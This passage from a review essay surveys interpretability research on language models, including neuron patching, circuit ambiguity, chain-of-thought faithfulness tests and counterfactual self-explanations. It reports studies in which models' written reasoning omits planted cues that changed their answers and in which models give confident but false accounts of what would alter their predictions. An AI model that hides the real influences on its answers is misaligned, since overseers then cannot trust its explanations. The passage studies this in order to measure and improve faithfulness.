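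This result largely excludes the hypothesis that these small models usually choose the rhyme from a plan stored at the line break. They might still choose it partway through the line. They might also keep the information in several places at once, or look back at an earlier rhyming word whenever they need it, in which case replacing one position would leave the rest intact. The result also doesn't show whether Claude 3.5 Haiku plans.

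Size may explain the difference. In *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, Hanna and Ameisen (2026) steered rhyme patterns and checked whether the words before the rhyme also changed. These words changed more than they do through random variation in models with 8 and 14 billion parameters, but not in models with 0.6 and 1.7 billion. This fits the idea that larger models plan, but strong steering in any direction might also disturb the text. To rule this out in a different experiment, *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) compares its steering with steering in a random direction.

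### Damage and redundancy

An intervention can change an output by putting the network into a state that never normally occurs. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, asked a small model for the capitals of countries and found 12 neurons that seemed to matter. Setting them to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27 per cent, whereas doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The effect also appeared with reworded and new questions. But these neurons don't hold the answer. When Yavuz gave them the values they take on other capital questions, the preference barely changed. Their values are almost the same whatever the country, so they can't distinguish Paris from Stockholm. The model depends on them for a nearly constant signal, and setting them to zero moves that signal far from its normal value.

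Yavuz also asked three models who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*. To answer "Scar", a model has to work out that the main character is Simba. When Yavuz copied in the activations of 12 neurons from the question "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", the answer became "Simba". Copying reversed the model's preference in 28 of 32 pairings of a model with a two-step question like this one, and copying into random neurons never reversed it.

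This is good evidence that the chosen neurons matter, but not that all 12 are necessary or that they represent only Simba. For *The Lion King*, between 4 and 8 of them were enough, depending on the model. In 17 of the 28 successful cases, two groups with no neurons in common could each reverse the preference. Copying values from an unrelated two-step question also weakened the right answer considerably, so part of the effect was disruption. Yavuz recommends comparing the chosen neurons with random ones and trying values from other inputs, because only trying other inputs revealed the problem with the capitals.

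Redundancy can also hide a cause. Hu and colleagues note that when researchers disable part of a network, later parts sometimes compensate, and by different amounts for different inputs. A component can therefore contribute to an answer even though removing it doesn't change the answer, just as Suzy's rock breaks the window although Billy's would have broken it anyway. Disabling several components together can reveal this, but the number of combinations grows quickly. Yavuz could test all 4,096 subsets of 12 neurons, but a group of 40 has more than a trillion subsets.

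### Several explanations that pass every test

Even exhaustive testing sometimes leaves more than one possible explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained tiny networks on logical functions such as XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A network could compute XOR by checking that at least one input is true but not both, or by checking separately for each of the two cases where only one input is true.

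One study compared candidate algorithms with a network by changing a step in the algorithm and making the corresponding change to the network's activations. An algorithm passes if the outputs always match. The study tried only two algorithms on an XOR network with two hidden layers of three neurons, and both passed, each in several locations within the network. A separate search found many parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, and each part had several valid interpretations.

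Méloux and colleagues consider whether it matters that several explanations can fit the same network. Someone who only wants to predict or control the network could use any explanation that works. But explanations that agree about a tiny network with four possible inputs could make different predictions once it becomes part of a larger one, and an engineer repairing a fault would need to know which part to change. Méloux and colleagues also discuss using stricter criteria and requiring an explanation to pass several kinds of test.

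Dellsén's more cautious advice is to infer only what the remaining explanations have in common. This works well where research supports a general claim better than a detailed one. For example, Hu and colleagues cite studies in which networks kept using much the same algorithm during training while the components carrying it out changed. A claim about the algorithm would be safer there than a claim about particular neurons. In the XOR network, however, the algorithm itself is in doubt, and the explanations that pass may have little in common beyond the behaviour they were meant to explain.

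## Can language models explain their own answers?

The easiest way to get an explanation of a language model's answer is to ask the model for one. The reply will usually be fluent and sensible. An explanation is plausible if readers find it convincing, and faithful if it reflects what produced the answer. Readers can judge plausibility from the text alone, but to judge faithfulness they need evidence of how the model behaves.

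### Deleting the professor

Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, use a common test of a model's explanations. Suppose a question has two answers, A and B, and the prompt mentions that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is B. The model answers B. Its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, gives facts that favour B and doesn't mention the professor, which implies that the professor's opinion made no difference. Researchers then delete the sentence about the professor and run the model again. If it now answers A, its first answer depended on the professor's opinion, and the explanation left that out.

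An explanation can also cite the professor when the model would have answered B anyway. There are four possible results:

| | Answer changes without the professor | Answer stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation cites the professor | passes the test | credits something that made no difference |
| Explanation doesn't cite the professor | omits something that made a difference | passes the test |

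An explanation can be wrong because it omits a cue that changed the answer or because it cites one that didn't. One set of cues changed the open model gpt-oss-120b's answers to general-knowledge questions 35 per cent of the time, and another set changed them 16 per cent of the time, so an explanation that always cited the cue would be wrong more often than right.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. If the professor's opinion and the facts would each have been enough to produce B, deleting the opinion doesn't change the answer, even if the opinion is what produced it.

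A planted cue also tests only an influence that the researchers already had in mind. Hase and Potts point to studies by Matton and colleagues (2025) and Arcuschin and colleagues (2026) that change concepts in the text and check whether the model's reasoning mentions their effect. With a loan application, for example, researchers could change only the applicant's sex. If the decision changed but the model's explanation mentioned only income, it would have omitted a concept that affected the decision.

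### Asking the model for the edit

Researchers can ask a model which change to its input would have altered its answer. Suppose a model predicts that a 60-year-old man with a systolic blood pressure of 135 has a high risk of heart disease. It might say that a blood pressure of 110 would have led to the opposite prediction. Anyone can check this by giving the model the altered case in a new conversation, where its earlier answer can't influence the result.

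Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, ran this check on seven models, including OpenAI's o3 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7. The models predicted whether a person earned more than $50,000, whether a house cost more than $1.5 million, and whether someone had heart disease. Each case had only two to four features, so the researchers could collect a model's prediction for every possible case, such as all 1,920 combinations of age and education in the income task. They could then find the smallest change that would have altered each prediction.

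Each model received two kinds of request for a counterfactual, one without further conditions and one with an instruction to change as little as possible.

| Measure | No further conditions | Smallest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Edits that changed the prediction, income task, average of seven models | 97% | 36% |
| Edits that changed the prediction, o3 | 100% | about 40% |
| Average overshoot of o3's successful edits (income, houses, heart disease) | 16%, 42%, 50% | 2%, 1%, 2% |
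| Edits that were exactly the smallest that would work, all models and tasks | 3% | 15% |

The overshoot is how much further an edit went than it needed to, as a share of the greatest distance between any two cases. When o3 had to edit a cheaper house so that it was worth more than $1.5 million, 46 per cent of the time it proposed the largest house in the data, which had five bedrooms and 10,000 square feet. This counterfactual is true but reveals almost nothing about the point at which the model's answer changes. The small edits look more informative but are usually false, which is worse for anyone who relies on them.

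Mayne and colleagues ruled out unstable predictions as the cause of the failures, because 91 per cent of one model's failed edits in the income task still failed under all 50 rewordings of the question. They also ruled out difficulty with measuring distance, because o3 always identified the closest of four cases. They then read 30 chains of thought by another model, DeepSeek-R1 70B, and found no attempt to predict its own answer to the edited case. The model often referred instead to an outside classifier that it could not consult. Instructing it to predict its own answers raised its success rate only from 21 to 23 per cent. Mayne and colleagues point out that standard training never rewards a model for predicting what it would do in another conversation.

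*An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) got better results with text. Ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families classified film reviews as positive or negative and judged whether a statement followed from a passage. Each model then had to edit the text as little as possible to change its own answer. The table shows how often this worked, averaged over three wordings of the request.

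| Task | Model family | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama (1 to 70 billion parameters) | 4% | 89% |
| Film reviews | Qwen (1.5 to 72 billion) | 12% | 87% |
| Does the statement follow? | Llama | 20% | 88% |
| Does the statement follow? | Qwen | 51% | 94% |

Each doubling in model size was associated with an increase of about 12 percentage points. Larger models also made more of their edits to words that people had marked as evidence for the right answer.

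These tasks were probably easier than finding the exact income or house size at which a prediction changes. In one example, the original review calls a film dull, predictable and unable to engage its audience, and the edited version calls it engaging, enjoyable and pleasantly surprising. Almost anyone could reverse a review like this without knowing anything about the model. The edit also doesn't show whether one of the three changes alone would have been enough. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the text each edit preserved, but nobody can search every possible text for the smallest edit that works.

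Their comparison of prompts shows that an explanation can become more plausible without becoming more reliable. One prompt asked the model to list the words behind its answer before editing them. Compared with a plain request, this prompt raised the success rate in 11 of 20 combinations of model and task and lowered it in nine, including all six with the three largest Qwen models. But in 15 of the 20, its edits best matched the evidence people had marked.

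### More confidence than accuracy

An explanation might still help people predict a model even if it omits some causes. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally (2026)* describes a way to measure this. Someone sees a question and the model's answer, then predicts the model's answer to a related question. They predict it again after seeing the model's explanation, and any improvement is credited to the explanation.

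Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, used this method with 28 participants and explanations by GPT-4. The questions had yes-or-no answers and required some general knowledge. Participants predicted the model's answer correctly 61.4 per cent of the time without explanations and 63.4 per cent of the time with them. The difference was 14 correct predictions out of 700, which could be due to chance. Their average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale.

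Explanations helped when they stated a rule that also applied to the new question. For example, one explanation mentioned free school lunches for eligible pupils, and a participant used this to predict the answer to a question about how many pupils were guaranteed lunch. Other explanations were persuasive but irrelevant. One compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and a participant took this to mean that the model would class police work as dangerous. Hong and Roth describe cases like this in which people abandoned a correct prediction after reading the explanation.

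Explanations raised accuracy far more when other language models made the predictions, by about 30 percentage points for a weaker model and 15 for a stronger one. But the language model's predictions matched people's only about 60 per cent of the time on the questions both answered, so its improvement is poor evidence that explanations would help people.

### Training models to explain themselves

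If ordinary training doesn't reward faithful explanations, developers could add a reward for them. Hase and Potts's method runs a model on a question with and without a cue, such as a professor's opinion. A second language model reads the chain of thought from the version with the cue and predicts the first model's answer without the cue. The chain of thought counts as faithful if the prediction is right. Otherwise, the first model rewrites it to state the cue's influence. Training then makes the faithful versions more likely and the unfaithful ones less likely. The rewriting made training about five times as efficient as rewarding only the faithful explanations that the model happened to produce.

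For gpt-oss-120b, this training improved detection of a cue's influence by 35 points on a measure that penalises both missed influences and false alarms. The model could still defer to the professor after training, but its reasoning was more likely to reveal this. On more varied edits, such as replacing "most" with "least" in a question, the simulator's accuracy rose by only two points. The improvement also didn't carry over to cues suggesting that an answer is wrong rather than right.

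Larger models were no more faithful than smaller ones before this training, but they gained more from it. This is consistent with the results on film reviews, because a model that can write an edit that works may still fail to mention every influence on its answer.

In August 2026, Karvonen and colleagues trained models on much more varied material: the experiments from CHIVE, their automated system for investigating unexpected behaviour. After a conversation, the model was asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed what it did, yes or no. The correct answer was yes if the edit had changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and no if the change was at most 15. Training improved the models' predictions about new investigations, including some with prompts from a different source. It also helped them predict whether removing a planted hint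 would change their answer, a task they had not been trained on.

Training the models to write open-ended explanations gave weaker and mixed results. One reason may be that the yes-or-no questions had measured answers, whereas the explanations used for training were probably often incomplete or partly wrong. This limits the method's practical value so far, because someone who already has an edit in mind can test it directly, while a good explanation would point to a cause they hadn't considered. Karvonen and colleagues don't claim that the trained models have special access to their own workings. A model could do well by learning which kinds of edit usually matter.

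### Searching the prompt from outside

Researchers can edit a prompt and observe how the output changes without relying on the model's account of itself. Goethals, Provost and Sedoc (2026) do this in *Prompt-Counterfactual Explanations for Generative AI System Behavior* to look for the parts of a prompt that led to a certain kind of output, such as toxic or politically slanted text.

Earlier methods for finding counterfactuals don't suit language models well. They are designed for models that output a class or a number, whereas a language model outputs text. Most of them also ignore the order of the input's features, but word order matters in a prompt. If a word is removed, someone has to decide what to put in its place. The same prompt can also produce different outputs, so the output might change even without an edit.

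Goethals and colleagues deal with this by generating several outputs from each version of the prompt, scoring them with a separate classifier, and combining the scores into an average or a proportion. Their search works as follows:

1. Score the original prompt, and continue only if the result is past a chosen threshold.
2. Mask each word or sentence in turn with underscores, and score the outputs again.
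3. Report every single word or sentence whose removal brings the score back across the threshold.
4. Try combinations of the rest, starting with the smallest, and skip any that contain an explanation already found.

In one experiment, GPT-2, an early language model, responded 100 times to the prompt "Create a horrible short story about a dog". Most of the stories were negative in tone, but some were positive. When the word "horrible" was removed, the average tone became positive, which serves as a counterfactual explanation of the original tone. Many stories were still negative, however. If the threshold were stricter and allowed almost no negative stories, the search might find a different explanation or none.

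Like a contrastive explanation (CXp), the result contains nothing unnecessary, but it is based on a sample of outputs. In one case study, two small models wrote news articles from headlines that usually led to right-leaning text, and the search looked for words whose removal brought the number of right-leaning articles below five out of ten. If a headline produces right-leaning articles 60 per cent of the time, masking a word that makes no difference will still bring the count below five about once in six attempts. A headline of a dozen words could therefore yield two false explanations. Generating more articles for each version would reduce this risk.

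Masking can also miss the effect of a particular wording. CHIVE found that a model turned a light-hearted comedy into a story of psychological decline because the prompt contained the phrase "I'm hooked on being accepted". The story remained a comedy when the phrase was changed to "I love being accepted". Goethals and colleagues' method allows replacements as well as masking, but someone still has to supply suitable replacements.

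### Do language models perform abduction?

When a language model explains its own answer, it appears to reason from an observation to its cause. Luciano Floridi and colleagues argue in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?* that language models only appear to perform abduction, or inference to the best explanation. Asked why a car won't start on a cold morning, a model might mention a weak battery and thick oil, then conclude that the battery is the most likely cause. According to the paper, the model is continuing the text with likely words, and the result resembles abduction because its training data contain many explanations that people reached that way. The model does not check its hypotheses against the world, and it often offers an explanation when it would be better to admit ignorance.

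Some critics think that comparing models with people who reason abductively is misleading. Floridi and his co-authors reply that they are comparing only the form of the output, which resembles abduction because of what the models learned from. Other critics point out that models sometimes outperform people on reasoning tests. Floridi and his co-authors reply that a model may have seen many similar problems, and that it may fail when the format changes slightly. A third objection is that abduction requires knowledge of causes. They answer that models absorb many causal relationships from text, such as that fires cause smoke, but have no experience to test them against.

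The reply about tests is hard to refute, because almost any success could be due to similar examples in the training data. Much of the evidence for failures concerns GPT-3 and GPT-4, and is weak evidence about current models. Writing one word at a time does not rule out intermediate steps of reasoning, and Yavuz's experiment with the question about *The Lion King* is evidence of such a step.

The claim that models cannot verify their hypotheses depends on what counts as the model. CHIVE's agent, a language model with tools, tests the causes it proposes. The paper takes the fact that the model needs tools as confirmation that a model alone cannot verify its hypotheses. That may be correct, but it leaves open whether the combined system performs abduction.

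### Choosing a hypothesis and thinking of one

*Wiring the 'Why'* (Salimi, Parnian and colleagues, 2026), a survey, separates generating hypotheses from selecting the best one, which makes abduction easier to measure. It tested 11 models on both stages, the newest of which was GPT-5.4. The clearest comparison comes from medical cases. When GPT-5.4 was given a list of possible diagnoses to rank, it placed the correct one in its top three 98.7 per cent of the time. When it had to produce the diagnoses itself, this fell to 63.0 per cent. The list helped a lot, since even a model with three billion parameters reached 70 per cent with it.

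The table shows the best score on four other tests of selection.

| Task | Best model | Average person |
|---|---|---|
| Explain what happened between two events in a story | 87.2% | 91.4% |
| Choose the cause or effect of an everyday event | 88.0% | 92.0% |
| Solve a long detective story | 42.9% | 47.0% |
| Solve a murder mystery with scattered clues | 68.0% | 92.1% |

Newer models may have narrowed these gaps. Results for generation varied even more. GPT-5.4 supplied the missing premise of an argument 99.6 per cent of the time on one test and 21.5 per cent on another. Salimi and colleagues suggest that the second test was hard partly because several premises could complete the argument, but answers were scored against a particular one.

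Scores like these don't show whether a model reached its answers by anything like human reasoning. Arthur (2026), in *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning*, looked for evidence by comparing how much effort people and models spent on each problem. In one problem, Alec works at a Renaissance fair, and later "they had to make it seem like part of the act". People had to choose whether this was because Alec had jumped up in front of everyone or because his phone had rung during a performance. The phone is the better explanation. Arthur timed 120 people, who each answered 40 of 160 such problems, and measured how much text eight models wrote before answering.

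The models wrote more on problems that took people longer, even after Arthur controlled for the length of the problem. The correlation ranged from 0.20 for the only model not trained specifically for reasoning to 0.55 for gpt-oss-120b, whose output length accounts for about 30 per cent of the remaining variation in people's response times. Models and people also tended to fail on the same problems. People were right 82.5 per cent of the time when DeepSeek-R1 was right, and 47.8 per cent when it was wrong.

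Arthur concludes that the models are reasoning, because models that had memorised the answers should have got nearly all of them right. The result does count against simple memorisation. But people did no better than chance on the problems that DeepSeek-R1 got wrong, so some of these may have had two equally good answers. On such problems, people and models would hesitate and often choose the "wrong" answer, whatever process they used. The problems also supplied both hypotheses, so they tested only the ability to choose an explanation, not to think of one.

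### Appealing explanations and true ones

*Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) argues that training favours what Lipton called lovely explanations over likely ones, because it teaches language models to produce text that people find compelling. The paper doesn't test this claim, but it measures how often a model's explanations match what happens.

One task required a model to make programs run faster by changing how a compiler translated them into machine instructions. Its changes improved the outcome 72 per cent of the time, but its explanations matched the measurements only 41 per cent of the time. In one case, the model's explanation was that its change would reduce how often the processor failed to find data in its fast memory. The program ran slightly faster, but the number of these failures hardly changed.

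The pattern was the opposite in the second task, choosing settings for training a neural network. The model's explanations matched the measurements 90 per cent of the time, but its changes helped only 60 per cent. For instance, it correctly identified a cause of unstable training, but its remedy made the results worse. Chacón Sartori suggests that the causes were easier to observe in this task, while the model could succeed at the compiler task with familiar rules of thumb.

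The experiment used only two tasks, so it can't separate this from other differences between them. An explanation also counted as correct if the measurement it mentioned changed as predicted, which could happen by coincidence. Still, the compiler results show that a model's success is not good evidence that its explanation of that success is correct.

Training may contribute to false explanations. Floridi and colleagues cite research by Sharma and colleagues in which people often preferred a convincing answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Training on people's ratings could therefore reward appealing explanations. Arthur notes that developers train reasoning models to get correct answers to problems with checkable solutions, which should reduce this bias in the answers. But if the reward depends only on the final answer, a correct answer receives the same reward whether its explanation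 is true or false. To find out how much training contributes, researchers could compare a model's explanations before and after each stage of training, and test both sets by changing the factors they cite.
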